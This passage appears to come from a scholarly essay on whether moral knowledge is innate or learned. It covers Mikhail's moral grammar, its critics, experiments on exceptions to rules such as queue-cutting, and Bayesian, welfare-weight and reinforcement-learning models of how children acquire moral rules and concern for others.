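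A rival explanation is that emotion produces the footbridge verdict. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. Mikhail classified 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas as battery or homicide, two as sexual crimes and one as a failure to rescue. He concludes that people first recognise a violent wrong and then react to it emotionally. His classification weakens Greene's inference, since it shows that the experiment compared violent crimes with a mixed collection of frauds, thefts and risky policies. But it doesn't show that the recognition comes first, because an emotional reaction to violence would produce the same pattern.

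### The poverty of the stimulus

Even if people do have a moral grammar, they might have learned it. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) therefore relies on a second argument, which Chomsky made famous for language. A small girl gets told off for hitting her sister, throwing a block at the dog and pushing a boy off a swing. All three scoldings fit the rule "don't hurt anyone on purpose". They also fit "don't cause harm at all", "don't hurt anyone smaller than you" and "don't do what makes adults shout". Nobody has explained the difference between a means and a side effect to her, yet she is supposed to end up with much the same rule as everyone else. In full, the argument is roughly this:

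1. Children come to judge unfamiliar acts by rules that depend on subtle features, such as whether the agent intended the harm.
2. The examples, corrections and instruction that children get are compatible with many other rules.
3. General-purpose learning could not pick out the right rule from that evidence.
4. So children must bring something more to the task, which narrows the choice.
5. What they bring is specifically moral, and not a by-product of abilities that serve other purposes.
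6. So some specifically moral knowledge is innate.

The variation Phelan describes casts doubt on premise 1, because if adults split almost evenly over Ned, it is unclear that they have all acquired one subtle rule whose origin needs explaining. He also complains that Mikhail's book never discusses the argument at length. Mikhail's reason was that we should find out what people know before asking how they came to know it. Phelan replies that linguists could appreciate the argument about language before they had a good description of grammar, and that studies of child development might help reveal what adults know.

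Critics who favour statistical learning deny premise 3, because examples can support one rule much more strongly than another even when they are compatible with both. Railton would deny it too. On his account, infants learn about intentions because they need to predict what people will do, so by the time they start to learn moral rules, they already have the concept that the subtle rule requires. The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies premise 5.

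### Prinz's by-products and Haidt and Joseph's prepared reactions

Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, counts a psychological trait as innate if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it. By this standard an innate capacity can be very flexible. A starling can learn the songs of many other birds, but its ability is still innate because it uses mechanisms that evolved for learning songs. A pigeon that learns to play a toy piano, by contrast, uses a general ability to learn from rewards. Fleas in a flea circus seem to play catch because the trainer coats the ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea knocks it away towards another. The fleas' aversion is innate, but the game is a by-product of it. Prinz thinks that morality, like the fleas' game, is a by-product rather than an innate trait.

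He concedes that people everywhere have moral rules. But nearly every society also has fire, clothing and marriage, which are probably common solutions to common problems rather than innate. A nativist therefore has to show that some moral rules are universal, that no other explanation of them is plausible, and that the innate machinery behind them is specific to morality.

Prinz thinks that even a rule against harming the innocent, which looks like the best candidate for an innate rule, is not universal. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, he reports, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from a neighbouring village. In some groups in the New Guinea highlands, homicide accounts for 20% to 35% of recorded male deaths. All societies forbid some harms, but people have accepted harm for the sake of punishment, conquest, beauty and fun. With so many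 exceptions, Prinz thinks the supposed universal rule reduces to "avoid harm except where it's okay not to". That rule has no content, because it would still be true with any other verb in place of "harm".

The footbridge case is a problem for this argument. If people objected to harming someone only when the harm outweighed the benefits, they should approve of Ian's push, which kills one person and saves five. Nine out of ten participants did not. Mikhail's prohibition is also narrower than a general rule against harm, and he thinks only special kinds of justification can override it. Prinz could answer that people in other societies would accept other justifications, and the Ilongot example suggests that some have. Mikhail and Prinz disagree about whether the exceptions to a prohibition follow from a few principles or could be almost anything.

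Prinz suggests that we are biologically prone to enjoy each other's company and care about each other, and that societies make rules against harm partly because of this, but he does not call the tendency moral. On his view, something like concern for others could be innate even if the rules that protect them are not. He is more sceptical about the distress people feel when they see a stranger suffer. He compares that sight to the sight of a bear, since both are signs that danger is near.

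Haidt and Joseph, who compare moral reactions to the fear of snakes, take a position between these two. They would accept a weaker form of premise 5, in which the child brings something specifically moral, but only a readiness to acquire some reactions more easily than others. To find these prepared reactions, they went through five works on human universals, cultural differences and the behaviour of other primates, and noted the kinds of event that, according to each, people or chimpanzees respond to with approval or disapproval. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity based on other research. Such a count shows which reactions are widespread, and Prinz's point about fire and clothing applies to it as it does to any other list of universals.

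Haidt and Joseph suggest that compassion evolved as a response to the distress of one's own child, but that starving strangers on television and baby seals now set it off as well. Culture can shape such reactions a great deal, but within limits. Laboratory animals learn some associations in a single trial and fail to learn others in thousands. Haidt and Joseph likewise doubt that any upbringing could produce people who love everyone equally, or who defer to those smaller, younger and weaker than themselves. A researcher could in principle test this by teaching children several unfamiliar norms and counting how many lessons each one takes. But any child old enough to take part has already had years of experience with distress and cheating, which could make some norms easier to learn.

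### Exceptions nobody taught

An everyday rule is easier to study than a rule about killing. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one kind of queue: at a deli (12 scenarios), for a bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In every scenario someone had a reason for cutting in, and participants answered yes or no when asked if it was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off the person cutting in and various people in the line would be. Finally, they rated how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in, a test known as universalization.

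The share of people who approved varied by degrees across the scenarios. If everyone had applied a flat ban, approval would have been low throughout. The researchers also considered a ban with an exception for people who do not want the main service, which would let a deli customer skip the line to replace a dropped spoon but not to order a sandwich. That rule would have produced two clearly separate groups of scenarios, so it didn't fit the results either. Approval was lower where participants thought the effects were worse, and it was most closely related to their answers about everyone cutting in.

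Awad and colleagues take the graded pattern as a first sign that people were not using a simple rule. The pattern does count against a simple rule that everyone shares. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so the percentages could also be graded because different participants used different simple rules.

In *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), 403 participants judged scenarios about waiting in line, in settings that included a classroom. Of the 86 people who judged each case, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line because her flight leaves in three hours. Other participants considered a man named Hank, whom a stranger asks to damage a neighbour's property. 3% thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, while 87% thought he could paint over a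 mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill his son.

Most adults have stood in many queues and might have learned the exceptions there, so Jin and colleagues also invented a rule. At an imaginary summer camp, children may not "cannonball" into the pool, either because the splash would ruin the artwork beside it or because the noise would distract the children making it. The 149 participants could not have learned the exceptions to this rule from anyone. Even so, 70% would let a girl cannonball to get away from a bee. When the rule was meant to protect the art, only 32% would allow it for a child who was too small to make a loud noise but still made a big splash.

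People seem to work out what a rule is for and what else is at stake. This general ability is also useful for recipes and traffic regulations, so these results give little support to the idea that moral exceptions need their own innate mechanism. But the results don't show that people learned to care whether the girl gets stung. All the participants lived in the United States, where people may be more willing than elsewhere to treat a rule as negotiable.

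The studies count against the idea that moral knowledge is simply a list of prohibitions with their exceptions attached. They don't refute Mikhail, because the purpose of a grammar is to handle cases nobody has listed, and the principle of double effect already involves weighing good against bad.

### A rule list at the deli counter

Programmers can write such a list, though. Suppose engineers build an automatic cashier for a deli and give it two rules: serve customers in order of arrival, but replace dropped cutlery at once. A man comes in shaking and asks for orange juice because he is diabetic and his blood sugar is dangerously low. Five people are ahead of him and the cutlery exception doesn't apply, so the program makes him wait. It has applied its rules correctly, but nearly nine in ten of Jin's participants would reject its answer.

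The engineers add an exception for diabetic customers. The next day a diabetic woman who feels well goes ahead of five people to buy a sandwich. They narrow the exception to diabetic customers who urgently need sugar, but then the program doesn't let a man who needs water to swallow an allergy pill go ahead. So they widen it to all medical needs, and somebody has to decide whether that includes a customer who is very hungry after fasting for 24 hours before a colonoscopy. Then the oven repairer arrives with some questions for the cashier, which are probably worth making everyone wait a minute but may not be worth making them wait twenty.

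Each correction creates new mistakes because the features of a case interact. Urgency matters less if someone further up the line is in even greater need, and a short delay matters more if the next customer is about to miss a train. If ten yes-or-no features are relevant, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and every further feature doubles the number. A general rule can cover many of these, but Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *When rules are over-ruled* that more general rules give less specific guidance. One of their examples is an office rule to buy printer paper with fast shipping when a client wants print-outs by Tuesday. This rule gives clear guidance but doesn't cover any other supplies or deadline, whereas "Maximise profits" always applies but is little help in choosing the paper.

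The engineers could end the list with "unless there is a good reason to make an exception". This would never be wrong, but the program would still have to make the decision that the rules were meant to settle. Prinz makes the same complaint about the rule against harm. Training the program on examples instead does not automatically solve the problem. Awad and colleagues note that a system that learns from examples is likely to go wrong when an exception is very different from anything in its training data.

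### What rules are good for

Levine and colleagues also argue that rules are useful because they help people act consistently and coordinate with each other, make free-riders easier to spot, and save time and thought. Defenders of explicit rules in machines can add that anyone can read the deli's list, predict what the program will do and find the line responsible for a mistake. These advantages depend on the rules' terms being easy to apply. A program can easily apply "order of arrival", but to recognise urgency it needs a further method, which may be as hard to inspect as any other. The same problem applies to the written principles that developers give to language models, because a model still has to interpret them.

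A machine with a fixed rule is also hard to talk into making exceptions. People who want a machine to do something wrong will describe their case as an exception, and a machine that weighs their reasons will sometimes accept bad ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask a machine to help with something that would normally be a serious crime, and one of them has a genuine justification. If the machine helps that person but also wrongly helps 1% of the other 999, it will help about ten people who have no justification. Refusing everyone does better unless wrongly refusing the one justified person is at least ten times as bad as wrongly helping one of the others.

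Rigid rules are harder to justify at the deli, because good reasons for going ahead are common and believing a false excuse only makes a few people wait slightly longer for lunch. The case for rigid rules is therefore strongest for a small number of grave acts. Even then, a machine has to recognise the act before it can refuse. A program cannot apply a rule against intentional battery unless it can tell what Ian did from what Hank did, and in Mikhail's theory that takes five steps before any rule applies.

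## Mathematical models of moral learning

The argument for an innate moral grammar assumes that general-purpose learning could not pick out the right rules from the evidence children get. This is hard to assess while "general-purpose learning" remains vague. A mathematical model has to specify what a learner starts with, what she observes and how she changes her mind, so anyone can calculate what she should end up believing. Some researchers have modelled how a child might learn rules, others how she might learn whose welfare counts and by how much, and others how an act might come to feel wrong because of its past consequences.

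### Learning rules from examples

Models of rule learning use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after some data *d* have come in:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*).

P(*h*), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before the data were observed. P(*d* | *h*), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(*d*) is the sum of the likelihood times the prior over every hypothesis under consideration.

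Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives a simple example. Your friend Elmo has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A contains one black, one red and two yellow beans, and bag B contains two yellow ones. Elmo is equally likely to use either bag, and he draws a yellow bean. The probability that he is using bag B is now

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

He puts the bean back and draws twice more. He gets yellow both times, and the probability rises to 8/9. Bag A is still possible, but drawing three yellow beans in a row from it would be something of a coincidence.

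The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), argues that children can work out the scope of moral rules in the same way. Suppose a girl at nursery hears her teacher telling other children off about water on the floor. The rule might forbid spilling water, or it might forbid leaving water on the floor, whoever spilled it, so that a child who walks past a puddle also breaks it. The first rule is act-based, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but not merely allowing it.

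Suppose that spills make up half of all violations of the wider rule, and that the girl hears five tellings-off, all for spills. If the narrow rule is correct, every violation is a spill, so the likelihood is 1. If the wider rule is correct, each telling-off had a 1/2 chance of being for a spill, so the likelihood is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. If she initially thought the two rules equally probable, she should now be 97% sure of the narrow one.

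Under the size principle, the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples gains the most support. When the narrow rule covers a fraction *f* of the wider rule's cases, *n* examples favour it by (1/*f*)ⁿ to 1. This advantage builds slowly if the rules are nearly the same size. At *f* = 0.9, five examples favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1. A single telling-off for walking past a puddle would refute the narrow rule and remove its advantage at once.

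*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May 2023) describes how Nichols extends this reasoning to other distinctions. One is between intended harm, such as making a classmate cry to create a diversion, and foreseen harm, such as setting off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. The outcomes people intentionally bring about are a subset of those they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against only those. That would give her part of the principle of double effect without an innate grammar. By the same kind of inference, she could learn that a rule against stealing protects only members of her own community.

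### Where the examples come from

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the real rule's violations. Suppose Elmo looks into the bag and always picks out a yellow bean. He could do that with either bag, so five yellow beans in a row would be no evidence of which bag he has. Teachers may be a bit like this, because a child spilling water is easier to notice than one quietly walking past a puddle. If the teacher notices only spills, all five tellings-off will be for spills under either rule, so both likelihoods are 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

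The narrow rule's advantage also vanishes if the girl learns only from her own misdeeds. Suppose she spills water five times and the teacher tells her off each time. Both rules forbid spilling, so she should expect this under either one. Her evidence for the narrow rule would have to come from the times she walked past a puddle and nobody minded.

Nichols draws on a collection of recorded conversations with children. According to May, these recordings suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. The recordings are good evidence of what children hear, but weaker evidence of why adults choose those examples or what children assume about the choice.

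The size principle also depends heavily on priors to exclude most strange rules before any examples arrive. In the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, a small girl gets three scoldings for hurting someone. The narrowest rule that fits bans only those three acts. If it covered one in a hundred of the cases that "don't hurt anyone on purpose" covers, three examples would favour it over that broader rule by a million to one. No child seems to learn the narrow rule, so children must either find it extremely improbable from the start or never consider it.

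Some of these priors could come from experience. Suppose you open twenty bags of jellybeans and find that each contains a single colour. If you then draw a green bean from another bag, you will expect the rest of that bag to be green, even if you have never seen a green one. You have learned something about bags in general, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people come to expect act-based rules in this way, because most of the rules they have learned are act-based. If nine in ten of the rules a child knows are act-based, she can start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will be too. One example of a spill doubles those odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

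This could explain why participants in experiments infer an act-based rule from a single violation. An innate bias would explain it equally well, but the two explanations make different predictions about a child who grows up with mostly wider rules, such as a rule that she must clear up any mess she finds. If the bias is an overhypothesis, she should expect new rules to be wide as well.

Mikhail builds into his moral grammar the assumption that anything no rule forbids is allowed. Nichols has a similar explanation for this assumption. A helpful teacher gives newcomers the examples they most need. If she lists some forbidden things and stops, they can reasonably infer that the rest is allowed. Nichols also thinks that children use disagreement to work out which rules hold everywhere. An Australian girl might think July is a winter month for everyone until she hears people in films call it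 a summer month. If she finds that people disagree about marrying cousins but agree about stealing, she may conclude that the rule about cousins depends on where you live.

### Objections to the rule-learning account

To compare the two rules about water, the girl must already have the concepts of an agent, causing something and breaking a rule. She also needs the concept of intention to learn about double effect. Nativists object that Nichols takes these concepts for granted, along with the candidate rules and the statistical methods, when they are a large part of what needs explaining.

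Nichols accepts that his theory doesn't explain how people acquire such concepts, though Nichols (2017), in *The essence of mentalistic agents*, had already used ideas from learning theory to explain features of one of them, the concept of an agent with a mind. A defender can also point out that every theory of learning has to assume some built-in starting point. Perfors compares a learner to an English typewriter, which can produce *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer or a poem in Russian. Every document it could produce is possible from the start, but someone still has to type *The Tempest* before anyone can read or criticise it. A child's brain may likewise be capable of representing a rule long before she first considers it. Any process that could add entirely new possibilities would have its own limits, fixed in advance.

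The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that most concepts must be innate, since nobody can test a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it. Perfors thinks this is true only in the trivial sense that a typewriter already contains *The Tempest* because it can be used to type it. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) notes that none of the earlier replies to Fodor has won general acceptance.

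If Perfors is right, the need for starting equipment favours neither side. Railton's account of prediction could explain how a child gets the concepts of agents, causes and intentions, but it is harder to see how a child would get the concept of wrongness from prediction alone.

Nativists also complain that Nichols shows only how statistical learning *could* produce moral rules. They claim that real children are unlikely to learn morality this way, not that it is impossible. Children end up knowing much more than the rules in his examples, including ideas about self-defence, duress, provocation, negligence and the duty to rescue. The size principle can help a child choose between a narrow and a wide version of a rule, but it is unclear how she would get the idea of an excuse from it.

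May is more sympathetic, but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. If people lean towards narrow rules, Nichols has to explain how they learn so many wide ones that cover such cases. He can reasonably answer that people complain about forgotten birthdays, and that one such complaint is enough to refute a narrow rule.

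I find May's other objection harder to answer.

In Nichols's theory, people learn moral rules mostly from what their parents and society treat as violations, so the theory is better at explaining how rules pass between generations than how they change. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, across a wide range of ages and religious denominations, so children learning different rules from their parents can't be the main reason. May thinks a larger factor was that when a daughter, friend or colleague came out, people could not reconcile the love or respect they already had for that person with their view of gay people in general.

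### Learning how much each person counts

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a model in which this kind of change can happen. Their learner acquires welfare weights instead of prohibitions. Let *R*ᵢ be the welfare that person *i* gets from an outcome. A selfish agent values the outcome at *R*ᵢ. An agent who also counts other people values it at

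*U*ᵢ = (1 − γ) *R*ᵢ + γ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *R*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone else. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent attends to others in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much *i* counts person *j* in particular. In the terms used earlier, the welfare weight *w* for that person is γα / (1 − γ), which is simply α when γ is 0.5. The researchers call such utilities recursive because one person's utility can contain another's. In an extended version, *U*ⱼ replaces *R*ⱼ, so that I can care about your children because you do.

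Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they will ever meet. In the model, α therefore comes mostly from general principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + the weights of all the principles that apply to *i* and *j*.

The principles concern kin, one's own group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. The extra term φ stands for any attachment to a particular person that the principles don't account for.

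Suppose Anna puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.25 on kin, 0.15 on her own group and 0.10 on all people. Her sister belongs to the last three categories, so her weights add up to 0.50. A neighbour in Anna's group gets 0.25, and a foreigner gets 0.10. If a favour leaves Anna 2 worse off and the other person 10 better off, its value to Anna is −1 + 5α, where α is the other person's total weight. That is +1.5 for her sister, +0.25 for the neighbour and −0.5 for the foreigner.

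People are not perfectly consistent, so the model makes better options more probable but not certain. With two options, the probability of helping is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × the value of helping)), where a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, the value in the researchers' simulations, Anna will almost always help her sister, but she will help the neighbour about 78% of the time and the foreigner about 8% of the time.

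A child watching Anna can use Bayes' rule to infer her weights from her choices. Suppose the child wonders whether Anna cares only about her family, with weights of 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on kin. Seeing Anna help her sister provides no evidence, because it is equally probable either way. But someone with the family-only weights would help the neighbour only 0.7% of the time, so seeing Anna do it once favours the broader weights by more than 100 to 1.

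The inference is hierarchical in that the child estimates Anna's weights and the average weights of Anna's group together. A few observations of several neighbours therefore improve her guess about one she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Their learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, all different and most of them by its relatives and its own group. Its estimates soon became accurate for those agents but remained very uncertain for the other group. The researchers gave the learner the list of principles, the family relationships and the group memberships from the start.

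### Adopting values

A learner can work out what other people value without valuing it herself. The model has two processes by which she sets her own weights. In external alignment, she tries to make her weights similar to those of the people she values. She does this by minimizing the squared differences between her weights and each person's, multiplied by how much she values that person and summed over everyone. Suppose a girl values her mother at 0.9 and a neighbour at 0.3. If the mother puts a weight of 0.30 on all people and the neighbour puts 0.10, the girl minimizes the sum by choosing the weighted average, 0.25.

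A child's moral concern can begin to widen through her attachment to a single caregiver. If she adopts the weights her mother gives to other people, she comes to value those people and then moves a little towards their weights too. She might also copy an admired public figure. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give Martin Luther King as an example, but note that a demagogue could narrow her values in the same way.

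Internal alignment can produce new values, whereas external alignment can only mix values that somebody already holds. In internal alignment, the learner compares how much she values each person, including her attachments to them, with how much she would value them based on her principles alone. She then adjusts her principles to close the gap. One example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with.

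Suppose Anna knows ten foreigners and becomes very fond of one of them (φ = 0.6). Her principles give him a weight of 0.10, but she actually values him at 0.70. Raising the weight on all people closes some of this gap but opens a small one for each of the other nine. If she can change only that weight, she minimizes the total squared gap by raising it by 0.06, to 0.16. Her feelings for one foreigner have thus made all ten count for more with her. She might copy the man's values if he were admirable, but she can broaden her principles to include him even if he is not.

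She could also resolve the conflict less generously. The researchers point out that a homophobic father whose son comes out might make an exception for his son, or love him less. Hatred has the opposite effect from love, so a crime victim who comes to hate the offender may place less weight on the offender's whole group.

To study moral change, the researchers ran the simulated society over many generations, starting with agents who cared mainly about their kin and their own group. In each generation, a certain proportion formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver:

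| Proportion forming a new attachment | Attachments at random | Attachments mostly to people they already meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Very little change | Almost no change |
| 25% | Impartial values dominate after three generations | Impartial values overtake after about ten generations |

At 15%, with random attachments, impartial values spread to the whole population, but only after many generations. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed, however many attachments formed. In another simulation, agents that started out impartial formed attachments mostly within their own group. They did not become less impartial, because they already valued those people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet.

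The ratchet works only if the attachments are positive, and hatred could reverse it. The simulations also do not show that internal alignment caused any real change in attitudes because the researchers, as they acknowledge, set the attachments by hand and chose how the learner would respond to them. The simulations do predict that friendships across groups should change people's values much faster than friendships within them, and that this should happen only in people who mind the inconsistency.

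The model can also include moral rules by subtracting from an agent's utility whenever an act breaks one. If the deduction is large enough, Anna will refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge even though five lives outweigh one.

### Learning from rewards

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of Morality*, explain moral judgment with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from good and bad results. The basic equation is

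new value = old value + η × (*r* − old value).

*r* is the reward signal, which measures how well the learner just did, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than expected. Suppose that each time a boy hits another child, the child cries or an adult shouts, and he experiences this as a reward of −10. If η is 0.5, the value he attaches to hitting falls from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75.

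A learner who relies on stored values like these uses model-free learning. It is quick because he only looks up the value of the act. In model-based learning, he learns what leads to what, predicts the results of this particular act and evaluates them. This takes more effort, but he can respond immediately when circumstances change.

The two methods can give different values. Years later the boy is an actor, and a director asks him to hit a colleague on the knee with a rubber hammer. He knows it won't hurt, so his model-based estimate is zero, but his stored value for hitting people is still −8.75, and he feels reluctant. Rehearsing will help much more than explaining to him again that the hammer is rubber, because each harmless blow halves the stored value, to about −4.4, −2.2 and then −1.1.

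The footbridge verdict might have a similar explanation. Pushing people has usually ended badly, so the act has a low stored value, whereas pulling levers has no such history. Model-based reasoning, which compares one death with five, favours both acts. Beckon is a problem for this explanation too, since beckoning to people is normally harmless. A defender could reply that the stored value belongs to a step in the plan, getting a trolley to hit someone, rather than to the hand movement. But the theory would then have to explain how people divide plans into steps, which is close to what Mikhail was trying to explain.

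Other critics doubt that rewards teach people much of their morality. Few people learn that incest is wrong by committing it. Nichols remarks that only a sadistic parent would rely on reinforcement when they could tell a child the rule. May replies that children probably learn from both rules and reinforcement. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, and over time the children find that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

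Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that values attached to particular behaviours don't generalise flexibly to new situations. They also point out that a child may learn something different when someone she loves punishes her than when a stranger does, even if the punishments are equally unpleasant. The punishment is evidence of the punisher's values, and she has a reason to adopt those values only if she cares about the punisher.

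### Where the concern comes from

A child who has learned a rule still needs a motive for following it. Nichols thinks people are built to follow rules, so that having a rule in mind gives them some motivation to follow it. This might explain why most carers would not take cash from a confused patient's drawer. But a carer who leaves the cash only because of the rule is not acting out of concern for the patient, and if the rule changed she would have no reason not to take it.

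Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the inclination to give other people some weight as a universal part of human morality, which the learner does not have to infer. Their model needs this assumption because a learner who gave everyone else a weight of zero would never change, even if she worked out everyone's weights exactly by watching their choices. In external alignment, she multiplies every difference between her values and other people's by zero, so she has no reason to reduce any of them. In internal alignment, she has no gap to close between her values and her principles, because both give other people zero weight.

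A child in the model who values only her mother, even slightly, can end up caring about strangers if her mother does. She needs some concern for another person to start with, but very little. An engineer who built a machine this way would have to put in the first attachment by hand, as the researchers did.

A learner might acquire the first attachment by imitation. In the model, α determines both whose welfare she counts and whose values she copies, but in real people these could differ. A boy might want to be like a successful older cousin without caring how the cousin fares. If the cousin is kind and the boy copies his values, the boy will acquire concern for others through a general tendency to imitate. Nothing in the mathematics rules this out. It is less clear why he would copy the values, since copying only the behaviour would make him seem just as much like his cousin.

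Reinforcement might also produce an aversion to hitting. In the example of the boy who hits other children, the −10 came from either shouting or crying. If it came from shouting, he has learned to avoid an act that gets him into trouble. Unlike a calculating egoist, he may avoid it even when nobody is watching, because the stored value remains. But his aversion is to the act rather than to harm, so he would hesitate to swing a rubber hammer, which hurts no one, and might feel nothing about clicking a button that empties a stranger's pension.

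If the −10 came from the crying, his reward signal already registers another child's distress as bad, which is what needed explaining. He might have learned this too, without any innate concern. When he hurts himself, he hears himself cry, so the sound of crying could become unpleasant through its association with pain. However, an aversion to the sound would give him as much reason to leave the room as to comfort the other child. The association should also weaken as he often hears other children cry when he is not in pain.

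Love for a parent could begin in a similar way. A baby's mother often smiles before she feeds him, so he could come to value her smile and try to make her smile. But the same equation would reduce that value once she could no longer give him anything. At a learning rate of 0.5, a value of 8 would fall to 4, then 2, then 1. Many people look after a parent with dementia for years without their love fading like that.

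For learned affection to last, the mother's welfare would have to change from a sign of reward into part of the reward signal itself. This is plausible, since people do come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted as a means, as a miser does with money, but none of these models includes such a step. If people generally acquire goals this way, they could learn concern for others from experience that at first had nothing to do with morality. If there is no such step, and people don't acquire values by imitation, some concern must exist before moral learning starts, even if it is only a baby's attachment to one adult.

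## Experiments in which people learn or work out moral rules

A mathematical model can show that a learner could infer a rule from certain evidence, but experiments are needed to test whether people do. Experimenters invent rules that nobody could know in advance, control the examples or outcomes that people see, and ask them about new cases. Most participants have been adults recruited online, though a few studies include children.

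### Learning rules from examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that the size principle explains why people read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. They found that participants inferred an act-based rule, rather than a wider one, from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle alone is too weak to explain this, because if half of all violations of the wider rule are intentional, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

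Ayars and Nichols think people pick up this expectation from the other rules they know. They tested this in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* by teaching some participants three act-based rules and others three wider rules that also forbade letting the outcome happen. The second group were more likely to think that a new rule was wide too. In another study, learning three wide rules had more effect than learning one. In a third, participants who had read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

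The bias therefore responds to evidence, as it should if it is a generalisation from experience. But an innate bias could also be adjustable, so these studies don't show where it came from. It is a little surprising that three rules visibly affected adults, because someone who knew 100 rules, 90 of them act-based, would still expect 87% of rules to be act-based after learning three wide ones. Participants probably treated the experimenters' rules as a separate family, much as a new employee doesn't assume that an office has the same rules as her old school.

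A learner also has to work out who a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island of about a hundred creatures, some Hibbles and some Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and described each as breaking a rule. The participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

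If the rule bound everyone, it would be quite a coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, but not for them all to come from a large majority. The table shows the probability an unbiased learner using the size principle would assign to the wider rule, and the share of adults' answers that applied the rule to the other group.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults |
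|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers move in the right direction, but they apply the rule to the other group much more often than the model does. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean towards rules that bind everyone. A fixed lean doesn't fit the numbers very well, though. To get 28% in the first row, the learner would have to start out favouring the wider rule by about 240 to 1, and the same learner would then give 99% in the last row. A learner with no bias comes much closer if the four offenders together count for slightly more than half of one randomly chosen example. The answers are then 28%, 40% and 47%. People might reasonably discount the examples like this if they suspect that whoever made the video chose which islanders to show. (These are averages, so a mixture of careful and careless participants could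 produce the same pattern.)

The researchers also tested 120 children aged 5 to 8. When the offenders came from the 20% minority, the 7- and 8-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38% of the time, and the 5- and 6-year-olds 66% of the time. The younger children's answers to these questions hardly depended on the size of the offenders' group, though they showed some sensitivity to it when they put the rule into their own words.

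Some psychologists think people automatically assume that a group's norms apply only to its members. These children tended to assume that the norms applied more widely, which suggests that a child who learns to treat theft from outsiders as acceptable may be reasonably inferring this from what the adults around her condemn. But the rules were about ribbons and hats, and the children belonged to neither group. They might be less willing to extend a rule if doing so required them to share with outsiders.

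Most acts are not covered by any stated rule. Mikhail's moral grammar treats such acts as allowed, and in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) tested what learners assume about them. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where the Rules of Mice contain only two rules. Forty adults read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and another forty read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average was 5.7 after the two prohibitions and 1.9 after the two permissions.

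The adults evidently did not always assume that anything unmentioned is allowed. They seem to have considered what a helpful teacher would list, as Nichols's theory predicts. If mice could go anywhere, a teacher would have little reason to tell them that they may visit the red barn.

Rules about duties had a less clear effect. Forty more adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. On average they thought the green barn was not off limits, but their rating of how permissible it was to go in (4.0) was not reliably above the middle of the scale. Children aged 4 to 6 were stricter, and 23 of the 33 who heard about these duties said it was not okay for Marky to go in. (The researchers had tested 103 of the planned 120 children across all three versions.) No version led adults or children to infer that Marky had a duty to visit the green barn. Yet people do recognise duties that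 nobody has listed, such as helping a stranger who collapses in the street, so these must come from something other than this kind of inference.

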